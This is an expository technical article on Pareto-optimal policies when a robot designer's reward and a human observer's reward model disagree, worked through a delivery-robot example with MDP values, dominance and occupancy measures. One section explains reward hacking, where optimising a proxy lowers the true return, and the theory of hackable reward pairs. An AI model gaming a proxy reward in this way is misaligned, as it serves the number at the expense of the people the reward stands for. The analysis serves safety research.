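# Pareto-optimal policies when a designer's reward and a human's reward model disagree

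## One robot, two reward functions

A reward function assigns a number to each action a robot can take in each situation. Engineers specify a task by choosing these numbers, and a program then searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total. The people who work near the robot usually have no say in the numbers. They judge its behaviour by their own standards, which researchers can write as a second reward function over the same actions. When the two functions disagree, the behaviour that scores highest on the designer's function can score badly on the human's, and often no behaviour is best on both. The behaviours worth considering are then the Pareto-optimal ones, those for which no available alternative does at least as well on both functions and better on one.

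Research on this problem has focused on robots that share a workspace with people. Much of it comes from Arizona State University, where researchers usually call it explicable planning. A robot's behaviour is explicable when it is close to what a human observer expects. The observer bases her expectations on her own understanding of the robot and its task, and that understanding may be wrong or may include something the engineer forgot.

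### States, policies and values

The standard model of a problem in which one choice leads to the next is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook treatment. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the robot can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, also known as the dynamics;
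- a reward function R, which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the chance of reaching a given next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and randomised if it draws lots. It is stationary if it ignores the history and the clock. To find out how good a policy π is from a state s, start the robot there, let it follow π, and write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards it collects at each step. The value of the policy in that state is the expected discounted sum

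V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over whatever chance events the dynamics contain. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The discount also keeps endless tasks manageable, since a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and not to infinity.

The return of a policy is its value averaged over the states in which the robot may start. (Some textbooks keep the word "return" for the total from a single run.)

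With one reward function and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy has the highest value in every state, and that policy is optimal. When the designer and the human have different reward functions, each policy has two values in each state, and one policy can be better than another under the designer's reward function but worse under the human's.

### Who holds which function

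*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) models the problem as two MDPs with the same states and actions. The first has the engineer's reward function and the true dynamics. The second has the rewards the human believes the robot has, and possibly her own version of the dynamics and the discount. The easiest case to start with is the one where only the rewards differ.

The motivating case is a robot arm that has to hand a box to a person. The arm can put the box down at A, close to her, or at B, further away. Using A carries a small risk of knocking over a water cup. If the cup is empty, the risk hardly matters and the arm should use A, because she expects the box there. If the cup has water in it, a spill could cause an electric shock, which the robot's model penalizes heavily, so the arm should use B. The person may not be able to tell whether the cup is empty, so she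 prefers A either way. A robot that simply conformed to her expectations would put the box at A even when the cup is full. One can read this disagreement as a pure difference in reward. Both parties could agree on the chance p of knocking the cup over and still differ on the penalty C for a spill, so that pC is large in the designer's calculation and close to zero in hers.

In that case the human lacks a fact, and the same is true in other published examples. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had a robot build towers from blocks that looked identical, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. The robot could tell them apart by their markers. In one test, its lowest-effort plan was to leave the heavy block in place and stack two light ones on top. This took more moves and looked roundabout to anyone who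 thought the blocks were all alike. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, describe a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. The car's sensing and steering may make those moves optimal, but a passenger who assumes it drives no better than a human will find them reckless.

Sometimes the designer's reward is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also imagine a robot with orders to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if moving around is difficult for it, breaking the bulbs may be optimal under its cost function. Explaining the robot's mechanics to the people in the room would not solve the problem, because the cost function omits something they care about. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) suggest that such omissions can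 happen because people don't think to rule out an unwanted outcome they believe is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Differences in taste also produce disagreement. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, use the example of a car merging into traffic, where the agent saves energy and the user would like to go faster.

When the human lacks a fact, telling her may be enough to close the gap. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats explanation as an alternative to changing the robot's behaviour. But explanation will not close a gap in preferences, since telling someone why broken bulbs were efficient will not make her want them.

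In real cases, the human and the designer can each miss something. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang built a version of the box problem in which a robot fetches a napkin for a person at a table with a vase on it. The designer's reward is 10 for putting the napkin anywhere on the table and −10 for hitting the vase. The human's is 10 for a napkin close to her and 0 for one anywhere else on the table. She does not realise how much the vase restricts the robot's arm. But the designer's function does not account for whether she can reach the napkin, even though the robot is presumably fetching it for her to use.

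We can't assume the designer's reward is correct, because the designer may misunderstand the task. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider a supervisor who writes the reward function herself but confuses the switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state. Any reward that looks right to her will send the robot to the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that works both in her model of the task and in the real one.

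The robot needs the engineer's reward function as well as the human's. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the human's model can serve only as a guide, because it can call for plans that the robot cannot carry out or that would take prohibitive resources. Such plans can also be dangerous, as the full cup example shows.

### The weighted objective

Sreedharan and colleagues credit the block-tower paper, which reached print in 2017, with introducing explicability. It dealt with plans, meaning fixed sequences of actions, and with costs, so smaller numbers were better. The robot was to choose the plan that minimised

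cost(plan) + α · distance(plan, the plan the human anticipates),

where α is a weight that someone has to pick. The anticipated plan is inside the human's head, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the distance from labels. People marked each action with the task it seemed to serve, or with nothing if it made no sense to them, and the share of actions that received a task gave an explicability score between 0 and 1.

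Explicable planning worked well in small tests. Thirteen volunteers watched videos of the tower-building robot and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10. The robot's optimal plans averaged 6.92 and the explicable ones 9.65. In separate simulations with a rover, a planner that accounted for the observer's predictions produced plans that averaged 0.4% to 12% longer, depending on the trial.

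Kulkarni and colleagues kept the sum of cost and distance but assumed that the robot had a model of what the human expects, so a program could compare the two plans directly. One of their test robots carried drinks and electronic devices on a tray. Taking both in one trip had the lowest cost, but people judged it risky because the drink could spill on the device. The explicable plans made separate trips and had a higher cost in every problem that involved a drink. In 2022, Gong and Zhang's *Explicable Policy Search* applied the weighted objective to MDPs, where outcomes can be uncertain. Their robot maximises its designer's return plus an explicability score multiplied by λ, which they call the reconciliation factor. The score measures how closely the robot's distribution of behaviour matches the one the human expects.

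Hanni, Boateng and Zhang object that this objective puts no limit on the designer's loss. Cost and explicability are on different scales, so α or λ has no natural value, and a weight that looks modest may gain a little conformity but cause the designer a ruinous loss. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang raise the same objection to any positive weight on explicability.

The weight α limits the extra cost only when distances are bounded. Suppose the lowest-cost plan has distance d* and the planner picks another plan with distance d. The chosen plan has the smaller weighted total, so its extra cost is at most α(d* − d). If distances run from 0 to 1, the extra cost can't exceed α. But Gong and Zhang's score is the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions that has no upper limit, so α alone doesn't limit the extra cost. Even with bounded distances,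 α only sets how much extra cost the planner will accept per unit of distance removed, and whoever sets it learns the actual extra cost only after the planner has run. Suppose one plan has cost 10 and distance 6, and another has cost 30 and distance 1. Raising α from 3.9 to 4.1 switches the planner from the first plan to the second, which triples the cost.

The objection applies to the objective, but not fully to every program that used it. The search algorithm of Kulkarni and colleagues takes a maximum cost as an input, which an engineer could have used to cap the loss. In their car tests, they set it high to reach the most explicable plans. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explicable planning is in general a problem with several objectives, and say they reduce it to one sum to keep the formulation simple.

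*Safe Explicable Planning* drops the sum. It sets an explicit limit on the designer's loss, called the safety bound, and replaces the distance with a return. It assumes that the observer is rational, so the higher a policy's return in her model, the more she expects it. Explicability then becomes the return under her reward function, which is the same kind of quantity as the designer's return. This assumption blurs the difference between what she expects and what she wants. Her reward function could describe what she believes the robot is trying to do, in which case a high return means that the robot does not surprise her, or what she would like it to do, in which case a high return means that she is pleased. Someone who expects a robot to be rude will not be surprised when it is, but she may not be pleased. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but the case for giving weight to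 her return is much stronger under the second.

### A delivery robot with four policies

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office. Each delivery takes it across a hall and then across a room where people sit at desks. In the hall it can drive fast, or politely, slowing down to let people pass. In the room it can take the short way, right beside the desks, or the wide way around them. Whatever it does in the hall, it arrives in the room next, and whatever it does in the room completes the delivery. Chance plays no part, the designer and the human agree on the dynamics, and both use a discount of 0.9. They differ only in their rewards:

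| State | Action | Designer's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | fast | 11 | 0 |
| Hall | polite | 10 | 1 |
| Room | short | 10 | 0 |
| Room | wide | 9.3 | 5 |

The designer wants quick deliveries, so courtesy lowers the designer's reward by 1 in the hall and 0.7 in the room. The human mildly prefers that the robot be polite in the hall and cares much more that it not brush past her desk.

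Two choices in each of two states make four deterministic stationary policies: fast-short, polite-short, fast-wide and polite-wide. The easiest way to find their values is to start at the end. The room is the last step, so a policy's value there is just its reward. Writing the designer's number first and the human's second, that gives (10, 0) for the short way and (9.3, 5) for the wide way. The value from the hall is the reward in the hall plus 0.9 times the value in the room:

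| Policy | Designer's value from the hall | Human's value from the hall |
|---|---|---|
| fast-short | 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| polite-short | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| fast-wide | 11 + 0.9 × 9.3 = 19.37 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| polite-wide | 10 + 0.9 × 9.3 = 18.37 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |

The robot always starts in the hall, so these values are also the returns. If it started half of its deliveries in the room, the designer's return for fast-short would be 15, the average of 20 and 10.

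The designer's reward is highest under fast-short, which gives the human 0. The human's reward is highest under polite-wide, which gives the designer 1.63 less than fast-short does. Driving politely in the hall lowers the designer's reward by 1 and raises the human's by 1, while going wide in the room lowers the designer's by only 0.63 and raises the human's by 4.5. Fast-wide is therefore better for both than polite-short, in which the robot is polite in the hall but cuts past the desks. Fast-wide gives the designer 19.37 instead of 19, and the human 4.5 instead of 1.

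## What it means for a policy to be dominated

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure compared and better on at least one. From the hall, fast-wide dominates polite-short, since both of its returns are higher. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. The Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto set, and their pairs of returns make up the Pareto front.

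These definitions are incomplete without a choice of measures, and researchers choose differently. Hanni and colleagues, in *Safe Explicable Planning*, rank policies by the human's values alone and use the designer's reward only in the safety bound, which determines which policies are available. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, treat every reward function as a measure. Whether a policy counts as Pareto-optimal can depend on this choice.

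### One reward function or both

Each of the other three policies dominates fast-short, the designer's optimum, if only the human's return counts, but none does when both returns count, because each gives the designer a lower return.

If one policy has a higher designer's return than every other policy, no policy can dominate it under the designer's reward and the human's reward model. A dominating policy would need a designer's return at least as high, and no other policy has one.

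The same argument applies to the human's optimum, so polite-wide is also Pareto-optimal. Fast-wide is neither the designer's optimum nor the human's, so we have to compare it with each of the other three policies. It gives the human more reward than fast-short does, gives the designer more than polite-wide does, and gives both more than polite-short does, so no other policy dominates it. Three of the four policies are therefore Pareto-optimal from the hall.

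This makes Pareto optimality a weak requirement. Fast-short meets it while giving the human nothing, even though 5.5 was possible. Pareto optimality means only that no available policy gives one party more without giving the other less. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that several objectives give only a partial ordering of policies, and that finding a single best one takes further information about priorities. Choosing between fast-short and polite-wide takes such information because neither dominates the other.

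Discarding polite-short is easier to justify. Roijers and colleagues suppose that whoever makes the final choice combines the returns into one score, perhaps without being able to write down the rule. The only requirement is that the score rises whenever one return rises and the other does not fall. Every such rule gives fast-wide a higher score than polite-short, so polite-short can be discarded before anyone has settled on a rule. No Pareto-optimal policy can safely be discarded before then. Roijers and colleagues cite one such rule, the Tchebycheff function, which penalises a policy mainly for its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal pair of returns. For every Pareto-optimal policy, some choice of weights gives it the top score.

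### Ties, and weak and strong optimality

The two-line argument fails if the designer has more than one optimal policy. Suppose the wide way also gave the designer a reward of 10. Fast-wide's return for the designer would then be 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, the same as fast-short's, and its return for the human would still be 4.5. Fast-short would remain optimal for the designer, but fast-wide would dominate it because fast-short's return for the human is 0.

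A program that maximises only the designer's reward could return either policy. An engineer can guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy by taking all the policies that maximise the designer's return and choosing one with the highest return under the human's reward model. No policy can dominate that choice, because it would have to match the choice on the designer's return and exceed it on the human's, and the engineer has already chosen the highest human return among the designer's optimal policies.

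Ties also require a distinction between two grades of optimality. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no available policy is better on both measures. It is strongly Pareto-optimal if no available policy is at least as good on both and better on one. "Pareto-optimal" on its own means strongly Pareto-optimal. In the tied version of the example, fast-short is weakly but not strongly Pareto-optimal. A policy that is optimal for either party is always at least weakly Pareto-optimal, because no available policy scores higher on that party's measure.

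Hanni and colleagues use "strictly dominates" for ordinary dominance, which allows ties on some measures. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) does the same. A reader who took "strictly" to mean "better on every measure" would compute the weakly Pareto-optimal set by mistake.

### Which starting states count

With a single reward function, some policy is optimal wherever the robot starts. With two, the starting state can decide which policies are Pareto-optimal.

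Suppose the delivery robot starts half of its deliveries in the room, where the short way is worth (10, 0) and the wide way is worth (9.3, 5). Averaged over the two starts, polite-short returns (14.5, 0.5) and fast-wide returns (14.335, 4.75). The designer does better with polite-short, so fast-wide no longer dominates it. Fast-short gives the human less than polite-short does, and polite-wide gives the designer less, so neither dominates it. Polite-short is therefore back in the Pareto set, as long as the robot may not randomize.

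Fast-wide gives the designer 1 more reward than polite-short in the hall and 0.7 less in the room. A robot that starts in the hall gets the gain first and the loss one step later, when discounting has reduced the loss to 0.63. A robot that starts in the room gets only the loss. These effects cancel for the designer when about 65% of deliveries start in the hall, and fast-wide dominates polite-short when the share is at least that high. Roijers and colleagues therefore warn that a problem with several objectives should specify the distribution of starting states.

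The alternative is to compare policies in every state. One policy then dominates another only if both parties' values are at least as high in every state and at least one value is higher in some state. Under this definition, none of the four delivery policies is dominated. Fast-wide doesn't dominate polite-short, because in the room it gives the designer 9.3 instead of 10. For each of the other three, the values from the hall are enough to rule out dominance, because no other policy is at least as good on both.

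Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier papers did not carefully separate these definitions. They distinguish comparison from one state, comparison by average over a starting distribution, and comparison over all states together. Their main example has two states and a discount of 0.5, and whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in either state next. The two actions pay (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. Consider the policy that tosses a fair coin between the actions in both states, and two others that use different odds:

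| Chance of taking the first action | Values from the first state | Values from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both states | (8.25, 5.25) | (12.75, 3.75) |
| 0.6 in the first, 1 in the second | (8.9, 5.6) | (16.3, 3.2) |
| 0.8 in the first, 0.7 in the second | (6.95, 6.95) | (13.65, 4.05) |

The policy in the second row is better than the fair coin on both objectives from the first state, and the policy in the third row is better on both from the second state. But each of these policies is worse than the fair coin on one objective from the other state, and no choice of odds avoids this. The fair coin is therefore not dominated when policies are compared from every state.

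Li and colleagues note that if every state has some chance of being the start, the Pareto set by average return lies inside the every-state set. This is because a policy that is no worse than another in every state and better in at least one also has an average that is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. Lu and colleagues prove two further results for ergodic MDPs, in which the agent keeps coming back to every state whatever it does. If the agent may use randomised policies, the Pareto set is the same for every starting state and every starting distribution. As the discount factor approaches 1, the every-state set approaches this Pareto set.

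The delivery problem is not ergodic, because a robot that starts in the room never sees the hall. Suppose instead that the robot returned to the hall for another parcel after every delivery, for ever. Starting in the room, fast-wide would give the designer 0.7 less than polite-short immediately but 1 more in the hall a step later, and this pattern would repeat. The gain outweighs the loss if the discount factor is above 0.7, so at 0.9 fast-wide would dominate polite-short from both the room and the hall. With a factor below 0.7, polite-short would remain undominated when the policies are compared from every state.

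The right definition of dominance depends on what the engineer knows about where the robot will start. The delivery robot always starts in the hall, so the engineer should compare returns from the hall and discard polite-short. Li and colleagues prefer to compare average returns because starting states in practice often follow a known distribution. Comparing returns in every state is appropriate when nobody knows where the robot will start, or when people may interrupt it and restart it elsewhere.

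Hanni and colleagues expect that execution may start in any state, so they compare the human's values in every state. They also require the safety bound to hold in every state, so that it holds from every step of a run. Requiring both conditions to hold in every state makes the bound harder to meet, which shrinks the set of allowed policies, but it also makes dominance harder to establish, so fewer of the allowed policies are ruled out.

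Comparing policies from every starting state is a cautious way to discard them, because each discarded policy has a replacement that is no worse for either party from any start. But it is a poor way to recommend policies, because it keeps the fair-coin policy even though anyone who knew the starting state could choose a policy that is better for both parties.

### A test for conflict

Sometimes a single policy is optimal for both the designer and the human, so neither has to give anything up. An action is optimal in a state if taking it, and acting optimally from then on, gives the highest value possible from that state. We can test for conflict by listing the optimal actions in every state under the designer's model and under the human's. If every state has at least one action on both lists, a policy that always picks such an action is optimal for both.

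In a single MDP, a policy that picks only optimal actions reaches the highest possible value in every state. A policy whose actions are all optimal under both models therefore gives each party its maximum return. Any other policy either earns the same pair of returns or is worse for at least one party and better for neither, so the Pareto front is a single point. This holds even if the two models have different dynamics or discounts.

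The delivery example fails the test in both states. In the room, the designer's only optimal action is short (worth 10, against 9.3 for wide), and the human's is wide (worth 5, against 0 for short). In the hall, the designer's is fast (worth 20, against 19 for polite), and the human's is polite (worth 5.5, against 4.5 for fast). If the designer's reward were also 11 for polite and 10 for wide, the designer would be indifferent in both states and the test would succeed. Polite-wide would then have value (20, 5.5) and dominate the other three policies. The robot arm with the box may pass in the same way when the water cup is empty, because putting the box close to the person then suits both parties.

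The lists have to contain every optimal action. Finding one optimal policy for each party and seeing that they differ doesn't show a conflict, because when there are ties, another policy might be optimal for both. Comparing immediate rewards isn't enough either, because an action can give both parties high rewards now and lead to a state that is bad for both.

If the test fails in some state, no policy is optimal for both parties everywhere. Whether this affects their returns depends again on where the robot starts. Li and colleagues prove that when every state has some chance of being the start, a deterministic policy with the highest return is also optimal in every state. A failure in any state then means that no policy maximizes both returns, so the front has at least two points. If the robot always starts in the hall, a failure in a storeroom it never enters affects neither return.

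### When two reward functions rank policies differently

The test for conflict looks only at the best policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied agreement across a whole set of policies. Reward hacking happens when an engineer optimises a proxy, meaning an imperfect stand-in for the true reward function, and the true return gets worse. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

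J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two reward functions. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable pair may still differ over ties, with one function ranking two policies equal and the other preferring one of them. The definition is symmetric, so it applies to a designer and a human without anyone having to decide whose reward function is the true one.

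From the hall, the designer and the human rank five of the six pairs of delivery policies in opposite orders and agree only on the order of polite-short and fast-wide. Their reward functions are therefore hackable relative to all four policies, but unhackable relative to a set that contains only those two. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also applies the definition to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a learned reward function.

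On larger sets of policies, unhackable pairs are rare. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that if a set of policies contains an open set of stationary policies, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. A reward function is trivial on a set if every policy in the set earns the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. The theorem assumes that the two reward functions share the same dynamics, that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable.

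A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy that small enough changes to the action probabilities can produce. The set of all stationary policies, including randomised ones, contains an open set. The paper's abstract overstates the result for this case by implying that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Doubling every reward in a non-constant function gives a second non-constant function, and the two are unhackable because they rank the policies identically.

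The proof uses the fact that returns are linear in visit counts. A policy's discounted visit count for an action in a state is the expected number of times it takes that action there, with later visits shrunk by the discount. Fast-short has a count of 1 for fast and 0.9 for short, so its designer's return is 11 × 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 20. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. All the points with the same designer's return as a given policy lie on a flat surface through it, and all those with the same human's return lie on another. If the surfaces differ, they cross at that policy, and the wedges between them contain points where one return is higher and the other lower. An open set extends a little way in every direction, so it includes some of those points, and the pair is hackable. The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide. The two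 functions then rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are also hackable.

Considering only good policies doesn't make unhackability less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any ε > 0, the set of policies whose return is within ε of the optimum contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take one action with at least some fixed probability below 1, such as 0.99. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes unhackability as a very restrictive condition for this reason.

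Finite sets of policies are the exception, and the deterministic policies of a finite MDP form a finite set. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot can't randomize, this pair is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy reward than another leads by at least 1, and the kitchen adds at most 1 to the other plan's true reward, so the other plan can tie but not win. A proxy that counted only the attic would be hackable, since cleaning the attic alone would earn more proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms. If the robot can randomize, even the first proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns an expected 0.5 under both functions, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

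In their second theorem, Skalse and colleagues state that for any finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. If the set has only two policies, for example, a non-trivial reward function must prefer one to the other, so any two such functions either agree or disagree completely. The four delivery policies meet the corrected condition. Some infinite sets that contain no open set allow such unhackable pairs and others do not, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of each.

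A designer and a human will seldom rank all policies identically, so the theorem implies that they will almost always rank some pair of randomised policies in opposite orders. They can still agree on the best policy. For example, three options might be worth 3, 2 and 1 to the designer, and 3, 1 and 2 to the human. Their reward functions are hackable because they rank the second and third options in opposite orders. But the first option dominates the other two, so the Pareto front is the single point (3, 3).

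The parties can also disagree about two dominated policies that are arbitrarily close to optimal. Choosing the first option 98% of the time and the second option otherwise earns (2.98, 2.96). Replacing the second option with the third earns (2.96, 2.98). The parties rank these two policies differently, but both prefer choosing the first option every time.

The converse does hold. If no policy is optimal for both the designer and the human, each gets more reward from their own optimal policy than from the other's, and these two policies make the pair of reward functions hackable. An unhackable pair therefore always has a policy that is optimal for both.

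Disagreement about lower-ranked policies matters when the robot might not find the best one. Skalse and colleagues chose their definition with learning algorithms in mind, which improve a policy step by step and often stop short of the optimum. A learner that had found only the second and third options, and was maximizing the first party's reward, would move from the third to the second and cut the other party's return from 2 to 1. A planner that computes the exact optimum of the first party's reward would choose the first option, so the disagreement over the other two would not affect its choice. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice.

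## What the Pareto set contains when both parties agree on the dynamics

When the designer and the human agree on the dynamics, a policy visits each state as often in the designer's model as in the human's. The models differ only in the reward for each visit. The achievable pairs of returns therefore form a polygon whose corners are achieved by deterministic policies, and the Pareto front is part of its boundary.

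### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the full list of its discounted visit counts, with one entry

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

for each state s and action a, where P is the probability that the robot is in s and takes a at step t. Li and colleagues multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1, but the plain counts are easier to follow by hand.

The robot can leave a state only as often as it gets there, so the entries have to satisfy one equation for each state s′:

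Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), with every x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The left side counts all visits to s′. On the right, μ(s′) is the chance that the robot starts in s′, and the sum counts its arrivals from the previous step, discounted once more. These equations are the flow constraints. For a delivery robot that always starts in the hall, they require the counts for fast and polite to add up to 1, and the counts for short and wide to add up to 0.9.

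Any list of numbers that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To find the policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

If the visit counts in the room are 0.3 for short and 0.6 for wide, the robot goes wide two-thirds of the time. In a state the robot never visits, the policy can assign any probabilities to the actions.

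The theorem on hackable rewards relied on returns being linear in these visit counts. Written out, the return under either reward function is

J = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) R(s, a).

Both returns use the same occupancy measure. If the parties disagreed about the dynamics, one policy would have two occupancy measures, and the rest of this argument would fail. In the delivery example, let p be the count for polite and w the count for wide. The designer's return is 20 − p − 0.7w and the human's is p + 5w, where p ranges from 0 to 1 and w from 0 to 0.9.

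### A polygon with deterministic corners

The flow constraints and nonnegativity are finitely many linear conditions, and discounting keeps the entries bounded. The occupancy measures therefore form a convex polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. For the delivery robot, the polytope is a rectangle with p along one side and w along the other, and its four corners are the four deterministic policies.

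Counting the conditions shows why the corners are deterministic. With n states and m actions in each, an occupancy measure has nm entries. At a corner, at least nm conditions must hold with equality, because otherwise the point could move both ways along some line without violating any condition. The flow constraints supply n of these equalities, so at least n(m − 1) entries must be zero and at most n can be positive. If the robot visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) uses this kind of count in its proofs.

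Because both returns are linear, together they map the polytope onto a convex polygon in the plane, though the polygon may be just a line segment or a point. Li and colleagues prove that every corner of the polygon comes from a corner of the polytope, and so from a deterministic policy. The converse can fail, because a deterministic policy can also map to a point on an edge or in the interior of the polygon.

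From the hall, the polygon is a parallelogram with corners at fast-short (20, 0), fast-wide (19.37, 4.5), polite-wide (18.37, 5.5) and polite-short (19, 1). The Pareto front is its upper-right boundary, which runs from fast-short through fast-wide to polite-wide.

Policies that remember the past do not enlarge the polygon. In *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives* (2006), Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger proved that stationary policies can achieve every point on the Pareto front of a discounted problem, although they may have to randomise.

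### Why neighbouring corners differ in one state

Along the delivery front, the robot changes its action first in the room and then in the hall, with one change per edge. If the robot visits every state, the policies at neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures always differ in just one state. If two deterministic policies differed in two states, an engineer could set the odds between their actions separately in each state, and the resulting occupancy measures would fill a two-dimensional face instead of an edge.

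When the returns map the polytope onto the plane, a face with two or more dimensions flattens into a line only by coincidence. Each edge of the front contains the pairs of returns that are optimal for a single reward function, formed by adding the two rewards with fixed positive weights. The policies at both ends of the edge are optimal for this combined reward, so in any state where they choose different actions, those actions must be equally good under it.

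The designer's reward has a fixed weight of 1, and the human's weight rises from 0. In the room, going wide lowers the designer's reward by 0.7 and raises the human's by 5, so the two actions tie when the human's weight is 0.14. This tie produces the edge from fast-short to fast-wide. In the hall, being polite lowers the designer's reward by 1 and raises the human's by 1, so the tie comes at a weight of 1 and produces the edge from fast-wide to polite-wide.

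Suppose the human's reward for going wide were 0.7 instead of 5. Both ties would then occur at a weight of 1. The four policies would return (20, 0), (19.37, 0.63), (19, 1) and (18.37, 1.63). Each pair adds up to 20, so all four would lie on one edge. The policies at its ends, fast-short and polite-wide, differ in both states.

Li and colleagues prove that the policies at the two ends of an edge almost surely differ in only one state. The exceptions have measure zero among all possible transition probabilities and rewards, so numbers drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce one. But engineers often choose round numbers, which makes ties, and therefore exceptions, more common. A small random change to the rewards will almost certainly remove these exceptions, whatever the dynamics.

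The theorem also assumes that every state has a nonzero chance of being the start state. This ensures that the policies at both ends of an edge are optimal for the weighted sum in every state. Without this assumption, fast-short and fast-wide could also differ in a storeroom that the robot never enters, and their returns would still be neighbours. The delivery robot violates the assumption if it always starts in the hall, but the conclusion still holds because every policy visits both states.

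The assumption matters more when changing an action takes the robot to a state the old policy never reaches. The old policy may specify a poor action there, because that action never affected its return. An algorithm that changes one action at a time could then miss the neighbouring corner, because the robot would reach the new state but act badly in it.

Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, 2026) found exceptions to the one-state rule in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine must balance a treasure's value against the time taken to reach it. Almost all neighbouring policies on the exact front differed in one state. The exceptions involved two corners where several deterministic policies earned the same returns.

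A more general theorem allows for ties. If two neighbouring Pareto-optimal policies differ in k states, a sequence of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies connects them, and each step changes the action in one state. At the weights that define the edge between them, both policies' actions are optimal in every state, so any policy that combines these actions is also optimal. In the altered delivery example, one such path runs from fast-short through fast-wide to polite-wide, and another runs through polite-short.

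The published proof makes the changes in any order, which again requires both policies to act optimally in every state. Without the start-state assumption, a path still exists, but the actions in states that the first policy never visits have to change first, and those in states that only the first policy visits have to change last. The robot then never reaches a state where it acts poorly.

### Points between the corners

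To reach a point partway along an edge, the robot has to randomise. Suppose policies 1 and 2 differ only in state i, and the target is a fraction b of policy 1's returns plus a fraction 1 − b of policy 2's. Mixing the two occupancy measures in these proportions and converting the result back into a policy shows that, in state i, the robot should take policy 1's action with probability

α = b·x₁(i) / (b·x₁(i) + (1 − b)·x₂(i)),

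where x₁(i) and x₂(i) are the total visits to i under each policy. The delivery robot's visits to the room are the same under fast-short and fast-wide, so α = b. A fair coin toss in the room takes it halfway along the edge.

Luo and Pappas derive the same formula for problems without discounting, where the return is the average reward per step over an endless run. (They work with costs, which only reverses the signs.) Each entry of the occupancy measure is then the long-run fraction of time that the robot spends in a state taking an action. The flow constraints become

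Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), with the entries adding up to 1.

The starting distribution no longer appears because Luo and Pappas assume that, under any stationary policy, the robot ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Its average reward therefore doesn't depend on where it began. If the delivery robot returned to the hall after every delivery, fast-wide would average (10.15, 2.5) and polite-short (10, 0.5), so fast-wide would dominate from either start.

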